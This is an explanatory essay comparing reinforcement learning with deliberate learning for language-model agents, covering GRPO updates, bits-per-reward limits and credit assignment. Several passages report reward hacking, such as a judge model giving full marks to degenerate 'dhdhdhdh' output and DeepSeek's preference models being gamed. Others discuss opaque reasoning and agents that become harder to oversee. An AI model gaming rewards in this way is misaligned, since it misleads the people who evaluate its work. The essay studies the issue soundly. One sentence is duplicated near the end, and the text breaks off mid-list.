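# Deliberate reasoning versus reinforcement learning as the route to capable AI agents

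## The two ways of learning and the dispute between them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, called a reward, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method is decades old and first became famous through games such as backgammon, chess and Go. Since late 2024 it has also driven much of the progress in language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and in AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model uses tools over many steps to reach a goal.

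Some researchers regard reinforcement learning (RL) as the wrong foundation for capable AI agents. They prefer deliberate learning, in which a system reasons about what an experience shows before it changes its memory, instructions or internal settings. Others hold that an agent can get past the limits of human knowledge only by acting and learning from the results, and that RL is the study of how to do that. Both sides want agents that learn from experience, and many recent methods borrow from each, but they disagree about how an experience should change the system.

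### Language models and how training changes them

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text.

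Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so the information it needs about the current task has to be in its context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier output it can use while it writes. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, compared information in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and information in the context to working memory. Patel had pointed out that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each token of its pretraining text, while the memory it keeps of its context grows by 320 kilobytes with every token, a difference of some 35 million times. These figures measure storage and are little guide to understanding, but they give a reason to care whether a lesson ends up in the weights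 or in the context.

Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer or act. Developers trained them to do this at length with reinforcement learning (RL). The model is given a problem and makes a complete attempt, including reasoning and actions, which researchers call a rollout or an episode. The attempt earns a reward, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then changes the weights to raise the probability of each token in rollouts that scored well and lower it in those that scored badly. Methods of this kind are called policy gradient methods. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematics answer or a test of computer code, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An older method, RL from human feedback (RLHF), gets its reward from a second model that predicts which of two answers people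 would prefer.

### Deliberate thinking, and learning that is still fast

Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and the labels that Daniel Kahneman gave them, System 1 and System 2, have spread into AI. The computer scientist Thomas Trappenberg, in *Position paper*, for instance, likens many abilities of deep learning, language models included, to System 1. Andreas Stuhlmüller carried the labels over from thinking to learning in Elicit's *Against RL*, an essay for the company Elicit, which makes AI tools for research. It turns on a two-by-two table, which looks like this with the cells filled in from his text:

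| | Fast and intuitive (System 1) | Slow and deliberate (System 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering** | The model answers more or less at once | The model writes a chain of thought first |
| **Learning** | A fixed rule changes the weights: pretraining, RLHF, RL | The system reasons about which changes the evidence justifies. How to build this is the open puzzle |

The upper row has changed over time. Early models tried to solve a problem immediately. Users then found that prompting models to think step by step helped, and developers later trained models to reason at length. Developers also began to use distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, to turn the results of slow thinking into quick answers. Stuhlmüller observes that a reasoning model would do terribly on any benchmark anyone cares about if it had to reply in a single token.

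Much less has changed in the lower row. He grants that developers have become cleverer about the data they train on, but each piece of data still changes the weights according to a fixed and simple rule. A model may spend thousands of tokens on a proof, try one approach, drop it and find a better one. When the reward comes in, the basic procedure does not distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't.

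He illustrates the alternative with an example from his own work. Suppose he launches a new feature for Elicit and hardly anyone uses it. The team may have built it badly, or users may never have wanted it. He can rule out a confusing design because the team had tried a prototype on users. The feature may also have run worse in production than in testing, in which case he needs to know why and how to plan differently next time. He learns several things from one failure, and he also learns which conclusions not to draw, which he suspects is the larger benefit. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment. A bare RL update would record the launch as a 0 and make everything the team did a little less likely, including the user tests as well as the mistakes.

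Stuhlmüller argues that RL wastes data because it learns so little from each case. He says this waste matters a great deal when someone has to go out and gather evidence, but less when a computer can simulate the task perfectly, as with mathematics problems, programming puzzles and some computer work. His more speculative worry is that a system can quickly learn which plans succeed in a simulator, while lessons about human values, or about what it means to accept correction, come slowly and from people. An inefficient learner could therefore become capable well before it had learned much about what people want, though he allows that simulations may catch up.

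He also argues that RL makes reasoning opaque. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, reported that R1's sister model, R1-Zero, wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and mixed languages. This is modest evidence of a general tendency. The underlying argument is stronger, because a reward for right answers does not favour reasoning that a person can follow. Stuhlmüller expects the problem to get worse.

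He considers misalignment the most serious problem with RL. RL searches blindly for whatever scores well, so by default it encourages reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Even if someone made RL efficient and readable, he writes, people would still have to rely on containing a system whose goals they could not guarantee. He wants a path from imitation to reasoning and planning that uses as little of this kind of search as possible.

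He still expected progress from RL, writing that it "has many wins left" and that the techniques then used on language models were primitive compared with those of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. He placed AlphaZero's updates perhaps halfway between System 1 and System 2 learning, because each one condenses so many long games. On his account, then, the lower row of the table is a continuum rather than two separate categories.

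Stuhlmüller also sets conditions that any replacement must meet, though he leaves the algorithm to others. More computing power must lead to better answers, so a method that reflects well but stops improving when given ten times the computation would fail. This condition alludes to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the lesson: systematic methods that exploit large amounts of computation eventually beat those into which people have built their own intuitions. The replacement must also be able to find answers that surprise its makers, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He thinks the job becomes much harder if all the system's knowledge sits in matrices that nobody can read. One way round this is to let the system surrounding a language model learn while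 the model itself stays fixed.

### Karpathy's complaint and his concession

Karpathy made a similar complaint in August 2024, though he was asking for more RL. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes him saying that RLHF optimises for what looks good to people, and that nobody had yet convincingly shown real RL on a language model in an open domain at scale. The next month, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model trained with RLVR.

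In an August 2025 post, which *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces in full, Andrej Karpathy called himself bullish on environments, where a model can act and see the results, but bearish on RL specifically. He distrusted reward functions and thought people do not learn intellectual tasks by RL, though they may learn some movements that way. He named "system prompt learning" as one early sketch of an alternative. In this approach, the lesson first goes into the context as text, and a separate process may later distil it into the model's weights, a bit like sleep does. He still expected RL training of language models to keep growing, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*.

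In his interview with Patel, Karpathy gave the example of a model that tries a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets the correct answer in three attempts. RL then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. A minute of work yields one number at the end, and the training program applies that number to the whole attempt. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would go back over it to see which parts had gone well.

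Karpathy argued that scoring every step, one obvious fix, is difficult because nobody has a good automatic way to give credit for a partial solution. Laboratories use another language model to judge the steps, but a large model misjudges countless odd inputs, and RL finds them. He described a training run in which the reward suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then degenerated into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge gave full marks.

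He also did not think that reflection (text in which a model explains what went right or wrong) was an easy solution. A model asked ten times to think about the same book chapter will give nearly the same response each time, even if each looks sensible by itself. Training the model on too much of this text makes it worse. In October 2025 he had seen papers on the review-and-reflect idea and expected it to lead to major changes, but nothing had yet convinced him that it worked at the scale of a leading laboratory.

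Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) reports a presentation by the cognitive scientist Anne Collins that partly supports his claim about human learning. Collins argued that people who seem to be learning from reward in simple tasks are sometimes combining a small, fast working memory with a slower habit system, without computing the values that RL models assume. That counts against RL as a description of people. But the habit system in her account does not respond to outcomes, so it is hardly deliberate learning either.

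In the October interview, Karpathy also said that everything before RL was much worse, since earlier training could only imitate people. In December, Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that RLVR had become the new major stage in producing language models. Models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back when stuck. These strategies would have been hard to teach by example because nobody knows what the best reasoning looks like for a language model. RLVR gave so much capability per dollar that it took up computing power intended for pretraining, and he credited it with most of the year's progress. Willison (2025) reported in *2025* that every notable laboratory released at least one reasoning model that year.

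Karpathy's October complaint and December verdict are consistent, because the first concerns what a model learns from one attempt and the second concerns what a laboratory gets for its money. His remarks on rewards are harder to reconcile, since he was suspicious of them in August and called them "non-gameable" in December. In December he was most likely thinking of mathematics and code, where a checker can verify the answer. He noted in the same review that models' abilities rise sharply around such domains and remain uneven elsewhere.

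### The case for learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the fullest argument for the other side. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of RL. They argue that a model that imitates people can reach a competent human level at many things, but human data doesn't contain new theorems or new drugs, and the best of it is running out. The data an agent generates by acting isn't limited in this way, because it improves as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs, which human mathematicians had written over many years, and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

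Human judgement can also limit a system that learns by RL. If an expert rates cake recipes before anyone has baked them, the agent can never discover a better recipe than the expert can recognise. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from what actually happened, such as whether the eater liked the cake, whether the student passed the Spanish exam, or what the carbon dioxide reading was. They argue that reasoning learned from people is limited in the same way. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might use Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each stage by experiment. Silver and Sutton say that an agent that never tests its inherited ideas against the world would become an echo chamber of existing knowledge.

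*Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025) recounts an older experiment that supports letting a learner act for itself. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network to imitate his driving in the racing game SuperTuxKart. Ross kept to the middle of the road, so his data contained almost no examples of how to recover from the edge. When the network drifted slightly, it reached positions unlike those in its training data, made a bigger mistake and left the track. Ross fixed this by letting the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its place. Within a few laps it stayed on the road.

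The experiment supports Silver and Sutton's view that an agent needs to learn from its own actions. It does not show that the agent has to learn from rewards, because Ross told the network what it should have done each time, which is far more information than a score. A 2025 comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, also described in Understanding AI, is better evidence for RL itself. On problems unlike those in training, models that learned by imitation got worse the longer they trained, while models that learned by RL did almost as well as on familiar problems.

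Sutton has since gone further. After interviewing him in September 2025, Patel summarised his position for Karpathy: animals make sense of the world without labels, and evolution gives them a way of finding knowledge more than the knowledge itself, so AI should start the same way. Karpathy replied that a zebra runs minutes after its birth, so it can hardly have learned to, and that pretraining is the practical substitute for what evolution built in. He had tried reinforcement learning without pretraining at OpenAI, years before there were good language models to build on. He worked on an agent that was meant to learn to use web pages by keyboard and mouse, but rewards came so rarely that it could not learn. Silver has left DeepMind to pursue the programme at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era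 of Experience* (2026). The funding reflects investors' confidence but is not yet evidence that the method works.

Silver and Sutton disagree with Stuhlmüller less than the titles of the two essays imply. In a footnote, they define an RL algorithm as one that learns to reach a goal by trial and error, and add that the adaptation may happen by any means, including changes to the context while the weights stay fixed. Under that definition, an agent that studied its failed launch and wrote itself better instructions would be doing RL. This report uses the term more narrowly, for learning in which a reward adjusts the system to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Silver and Sutton also want agents to build and plan with a world model, a representation of how an environment works that predicts the results of actions. Stuhlmüller wants world models too, provided that people can read them.

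They disagree about that proviso. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to find more efficient ones. Stuhlmüller also expects this, but sees it as a danger. Silver and Sutton accept that such agents may be harder to interpret, and that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. They suggest that a reward function could learn from users' satisfaction and distress, so that people could correct a bad goal before it did great harm, but they admit that this offers no guarantee. The method would also have to rely on slow human feedback, which Stuhlmüller argues is the kind RL uses worst.

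### Three questions that need separate answers

Debates about RL often mix three questions: whether it is too inefficient, whether deliberate methods learn better, and which approach produces safer agents. Answering one settles little about the others. RL could fail to use most of the information in each attempt and still outperform every alternative built so far, which is close to what Karpathy said in October 2025. An agent that learns deliberately could also draw correct lessons from every failure and use them to pursue a bad goal.

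Efficiency can mean how much a learner improves per attempt, called sample efficiency, or how much it improves per unit of computation. Toby Ord uses the second measure in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The two measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented figures, that plain RL needs 1,000 attempts to master a task, each using one unit of computation. A reflective method needs only 50 attempts but spends 30 more units thinking about each one. It is twenty times as efficient per attempt, yet it uses 1,550 units in total, compared with 1,000 for plain RL. An AI lab should therefore choose plain RL for mathematics problems, which a computer can pose and mark. Now suppose each attempt also requires a laboratory test or a product launch that costs as much as 100 units of computation. Plain RL then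 costs the equivalent of 101,000 units, and the reflective method 6,550.

Most published successes of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are on tasks where an attempt takes little time. The health, education and science agents that Silver and Sutton describe would have to learn largely from tasks where a single attempt can take months.

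## What a language model learns from one reward

How much a model can learn from one reward depends on how the training program uses it, whether the attempt took a second or half a year. The usual procedure for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematics and then used it in later models.

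### One update, step by step

A GRPO update starts with a group of rollouts, which are separate attempts at the same problem. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step for R1-Zero, the model DeepSeek trained by RL alone, used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 in total. A right answer to a mathematics problem earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model earned a second reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

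The training program then works out how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. Researchers call the result the rollout's advantage. In the simplest version it is the reward minus the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The program then moves the weights in the direction

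$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole rollout $y_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that probability fastest. The log-probability of a rollout is just the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the one number $A_i$ multiplies all of them.

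Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so every token of the two successes gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token of the six failures gets −0.25. One of the successes may include two thousand tokens on a substitution that led nowhere, and those tokens also get 0.75. One of the failures may have been correct until an arithmetic slip in the last line, but everything before the slip still gets −0.25.

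This is the behaviour Karpathy complained about, and his description is accurate for a single rollout. Over a group, some of the errors cancel. If all eight attempts open with the same useless substitution, the two successes push it up by 2 × 0.75 and the six failures push it down by 6 × 0.25, so the net push is zero. If it appears in all six failures but only one success, the net push is 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, and the model becomes less likely to try it again. But if it appears in one success and nowhere else, it gets the full +0.75, just like the step that solved the problem. Policy gradient methods therefore perform a kind of credit assignment by counting across many rollouts, and the count is noisy when there are few.

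DeepSeek's version limits how far the model changes in two ways. It caps how much a change in a rollout's probability can add to an update, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps.

It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successes get +1.73 and the failures −0.58. The division looks like housekeeping, but it changes which problems the model learns most from. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass-or-fail rewards with $k$ successes the update is exactly

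$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the successful rollouts and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the failures. The difference between the two sets the direction of the update, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ sets its size. Without the division, the size is $\sigma^2$. For a group of eight the numbers come out like this:

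| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success / failure, mean subtracted | The same, divided by σ | Update size with division | Update size without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
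| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 | 0 |

With the division, a problem that the model solves once in eight tries counts for about two thirds as much as one it solves half the time, and without the division it counts for less than half as much. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the total update coming from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. The RLHF textbook treats this as a bias, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove it. The bias may be useful, though. In a simulation of 6,000 artificial problems, each reduced to a single adjustable number, the version with the division improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. The simulation did not use a language model, so its result is only a reason to run the test on one.

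The top and bottom rows of the table, where all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, matter more for the dispute. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts has all the same result is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that eight attempts all fail is $0.99^8$, or 92%, so only about 8% of groups contain a success to learn from. Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with no variation in reward at 44% on Big-Math for groups of eight, a common size.

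DAPO discards the groups that give no signal and samples more problems to replace them. This makes each update fuller, but the discarded rollouts still use compute. Larger groups also help, though the number of attempts needed rises steeply with difficulty. To get 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would give, a group needs 11 attempts if the model solves the problem half the time, and 69 if it solves it 5% of the time.

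### Counting the bits

The information in a reward can be measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord used this measure to compare RL with pretraining and found a very large gap.

In pretraining, picking the right token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 or 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model could learn at most that much from each token. Once it has learned how common each token is, the limit falls to around 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the model already predicts most of what comes next, and Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits from each further token. He checks this against the size of GPT-4, which he takes to have roughly a trillion weights and to have trained on roughly ten trillion tokens. That leaves storage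 for about 3 bits per token. He acknowledges that the match is partly luck, since the check assumes the model wastes no storage.

In RL, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for a whole rollout. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the American mathematics competition AIME, and an update in May 2025 used about 23,000. Ord therefore puts the information at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For longer tasks, he looks at tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including input. Ord guesses that a million of these might be output, which would bring RL on such tasks below one bit per million tokens. He concludes that the move from pretraining to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

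The length of the rollout accounts for most of that gap. A separate loss comes from how little a pass-or-fail result reveals when the model nearly always fails. Suppose the answer is a single token, to keep things simple, and the model gives the right one a probability of $p$. Someone who shows it the right answer supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits, because the less likely the model thought the answer, the more it learns from seeing it. Someone who only marks the model's own guess right or wrong supplies, on average, the entropy of that result:

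$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

When $p$ is one in a thousand, seeing the answer gives the model nearly 900 times as much information as getting a mark. The two are equal at one in two, and above that the mark gives more. Plotting the two columns against $p$ on a linear scale would be misleading, because RL would be ahead over half the graph. A model that starts out ignorant has to improve from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and the scaling trends of pretraining suggest that each tenfold step takes a similar amount of computation. RL provides almost no information during most of that improvement.

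The information also arrives unevenly, which the average doesn't show. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a success carries 10 bits, as much as seeing the answer, because it is just as surprising. A failure carries about 0.0014 bits. The objection that a rare success carries more information than a common one is correct, but the formula already includes this, since 10 bits once in a thousand attempts is 0.01 bits per attempt. The unevenness also harms training, because most batches contain no success and then one batch produces a single large update.

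Developers therefore have a reason to choose problems that the model solves about half the time and to make them harder as it improves. Self-play does this automatically. AlphaZero's opponent was always about as good as AlphaZero, so either side was about equally likely to win. Ord notes in a footnote that the formula also matters for reliability. Many practical uses need a success rate above 99%, and a model already near that level gets less than a tenth of a bit from each attempt.

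### How little an RL run has to store

If a reward carries so little information, a whole RL run should need very little capacity in the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this prediction in September 2025.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to train a large model with fewer computing resources. It adds a small adapter to each weight matrix, so that a matrix $W$ becomes $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. Both are long and thin, and their narrow dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers are trained. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the adapters for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 contain about 3 million numbers.

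The Thinking Machines researchers used policy gradient to train that model on school and competition mathematics, comparing adapters of various sizes with full training. Rank-1 adapters did as well as training all 8 billion weights. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different base model, Qwen3-8B, and a larger, harder set of problems, and the learning curves for different ranks were almost identical. The small adapters also produced the same longer chains of thought, with the same backtracking and checking. In imitation training on worked examples, small adapters kept up at first but fell behind roughly when they reached their capacity.

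The competition run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter's 3 million parameters were enough to store them. R1-Zero's training took 5.3 million rollouts, and the same researchers predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce it too.

Thinking Machines Lab also sketches a proof of the limit. In the update $A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$, the gradient depends only on what the model wrote and its current weights, not on the reward. All the information about which behaviour earns reward therefore comes through the advantage $A_i$, and no later calculation can add to it. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, an episode supplies at most about $\log_2 B$ bits, however large the model is. If the model never earns a reward, the advantage never varies and its episodes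 supply no such information.

The limit applies to policy gradient methods, as the article points out, and may not apply to other kinds of RL. An agent that also learned to predict what its environment would do next could learn from every observation, including those in a failed attempt. That is one argument for the world models that Stuhlmüller, like Silver and Sutton, wants.

Five months later, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They built an adapter that can shrink to a single trainable number. The trainable numbers control fixed random matrices, which adjust the directions in which each weight matrix already acts most strongly. Every layer can share the same numbers. With 13 of them (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word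 problems, after GRPO training. With 120, it reached 95%. Imitation training with adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

The size of the gain is less certain because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. If the 76% given in the text is right, training 13 numbers added 15 points. If the 88.2% in the main results is right, a figure taken from another group's study, the gain was under 4 points and imitation made the model worse. The harder tests leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model scored 40.3%, the 13-number version 50.1%, a 196-number version 53.2% and the fully trained model 55.2%. The first and last of these scores also come from the other group's study, so small differences mean little, but differences between the studies are unlikely to account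 for a ten-point gain from 13 numbers, which take up only 26 bytes.

This result is more extreme than Ord's argument requires. The GSM8K run used four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, for a total of 90,000 rollouts and up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits. The reward therefore supplied far more information than the model needed for most of its improvement, so the narrow channel did not limit learning, at least on this task.

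A model probably can't learn mathematics in 208 bits (26 bytes). Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for instance by making it write longer answers. Differences between models support this explanation. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than small ones. These results all come from mathematics, so they don't show that 26 bytes would be enough for chemistry or fiction.

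### Why a few bits go so far

Ord presents his numbers as upper limits on how much a model can learn. A model need not absorb all the information it receives, so a higher limit in pretraining does not guarantee that it learns more. Bits also differ in value. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards, while whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

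These caveats matter a lot because RL improves a strong model much faster than the raw bit count suggests. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME problems in 10,400 steps. Its 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most about 5.3 million bits of information about right answers. At 3 bits per token, a model late in pretraining gets that much from under two million tokens of ordinary text, or perhaps a dozen novels, and no one would expect that much extra text to enable a model to pass a mathematics competition. A strong model often improves visibly within ten steps of RL, whereas ten steps of pretraining make no noticeable difference. Within a few hundred or a few thousand steps of RL, the model can go from barely managing a task to nearly always completing it.

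The most likely explanation is that the reward concerns only the task. A person's written solution to a problem contains the idea that solves it, along with choices of notation, order and phrasing. A model that learns by imitation has to fit all of these, because nothing marks which tokens mattered. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is why imitation needs so much more capacity. In RL, the model writes new attempts each time, and features that don't affect success appear in both successful and failed attempts and cancel out, as the useless substitution did in the group of eight. The signal that remains is small, but nearly all of it is about how to succeed.

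A developer can train a model to imitate its own successful rollouts token by token. This usually works worse than RL, even though it gives a signal on every token. If bits per token determined which method works better, imitation should beat RL by a wide margin.

The same explanation implies that a well-aimed signal is enough only when the model is already within a few bits of success. It can't supply the vast number of bits needed to learn a language from nothing, or to acquire whatever else makes the first success possible. Earlier RL systems that started from nothing needed huge amounts of play to master Atari games that a person, who can already see and has some idea of what a ladder is, picks up in minutes. Karpathy's web agent at OpenAI, which almost never stumbled on a reward, failed for the same reason. R1-Zero succeeded, but its base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens,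 including a large amount of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this training with giving the model plausible candidate solutions for RL to select from.

Ordinary web text contains few examples of an agent working through a long task with tools, so many developers now add a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and RL. In this stage, the model predicts tokens in data that resembles the target task until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. Because this training supplies many bits per token, the model does most of its learning here, and RL then refines what it has learned.

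Ord suspects that the low information rate of RL also limits how broadly a system improves. A signal aimed at one task should have little effect on others, and his guess is that RL takes a system deep into a narrow skill without adding much breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems fit this pattern. Training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another, and the company's superhuman Go agent could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models to predict text on all kinds of subjects, and they improved at thousands of tasks nobody had chosen. If Ord is right, then as laboratories shift computation towards RL, a model's good score on a test it was trained for will be weaker evidence of its other abilities. He calls this a hypothesis and doesn't offer a measurement. The concern is separate from his estimates of how much RL computation a given improvement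 takes.

### Giving credit to parts of an attempt

The simplest reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but a designer can use a richer one. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits and a reward stored as a 16-bit number at most 16, while 1,024 tokens of written feedback could in principle carry about 17,600. These figures, like Ord's, are upper limits, and the last one assumes that every token is unpredictable, which is never true of readable feedback. Ord also doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of a finely graded score.

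A finer score for the whole attempt would still apply to every token equally. To assign credit more precisely, the training program needs an estimate of how well the attempt was going at each stage. The traditional tool is a value function, a second model that reads an unfinished rollout and predicts the final reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, uses one. Suppose the value model estimates the chance of success at 0.3 at the start and 0.7 after the main model finds the right substitution. The tokens in that step can then get +0.4. If a later mistake lowers the estimate to 0.5, the tokens in that mistake get −0.2, even if the attempt ends in success.

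This would answer Karpathy's complaint if the estimates were good, but *DeepSeek-R1* explains why they often aren't. The value model has to learn to predict the outcome from a partial rollout, with only the final reward as evidence. Reasoning models make this harder because they revise and contradict what they wrote earlier, so the first half of a rollout may be a poor guide to how it ends. A value model also takes a lot of memory and computation, since it is usually about as large as the model it assists.

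DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-weight model. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on its running estimates. At the usual value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but at 1.0 it nearly caught up. When λ is 1, PPO still compares the final reward with the estimate at each token, but it no longer uses later estimates to judge earlier steps. PPO therefore did better when it relied less on step-by-step judgement, which was supposed to be its advantage.

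Another remedy is to score each step directly, which researchers call a process reward. GRPO can use these scores by setting a step's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onwards, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a wrong step no longer has to share the credit for a successful solution. DeepSeek tried process rewards early in R1's development and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also reports that if a model does the judging, reward hacking is inevitable and the judge has to be retrained repeatedly.

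Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" was an example of the last problem, and R1's training provides another. Its final round of RL used learned models of human preference to score general conversation, but DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer training with them led to reward hacking. A more basic difficulty with judging each reasoning step is that a false start sometimes leads to the answer, so a judge that marks it down could discourage useful exploration.

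a false start is sometimes what leads to the answer, and a judge that marks it down could discourage useful exploration.

DeepSeek also abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero used to look ahead in games. With this technique, the system tries several continuations from the same point instead of writing one rollout from start to finish. It estimates how promising each continuation is and spends more effort on the better ones. The search needs a value model to guide it, and DeepSeek found that model hard to train, so the system could not keep improving itself through search.

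Both failures date from early in one project, and at least one later result goes the other way. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into RLVR training and assigns separate advantages to different points in the tree. It tests its components by adding them one at a time, starting from a 1.5-billion-weight model, and attributes the gains to systematic exploration combined with finer credit assignment. Learning from the wrong attempt the model was most confident in beat learning from a random wrong attempt by 0.86 points on average. This is evidence that search can help a small model with mathematics, but DeepSeek's difficulties might return with a much larger model or a less tidy subject.

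Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, take a simpler route and divide the task, so that each part earns its own reward. They blame GRPO's uniform advantage for the long and repetitive reasoning of models like R1. Their training has four stages:

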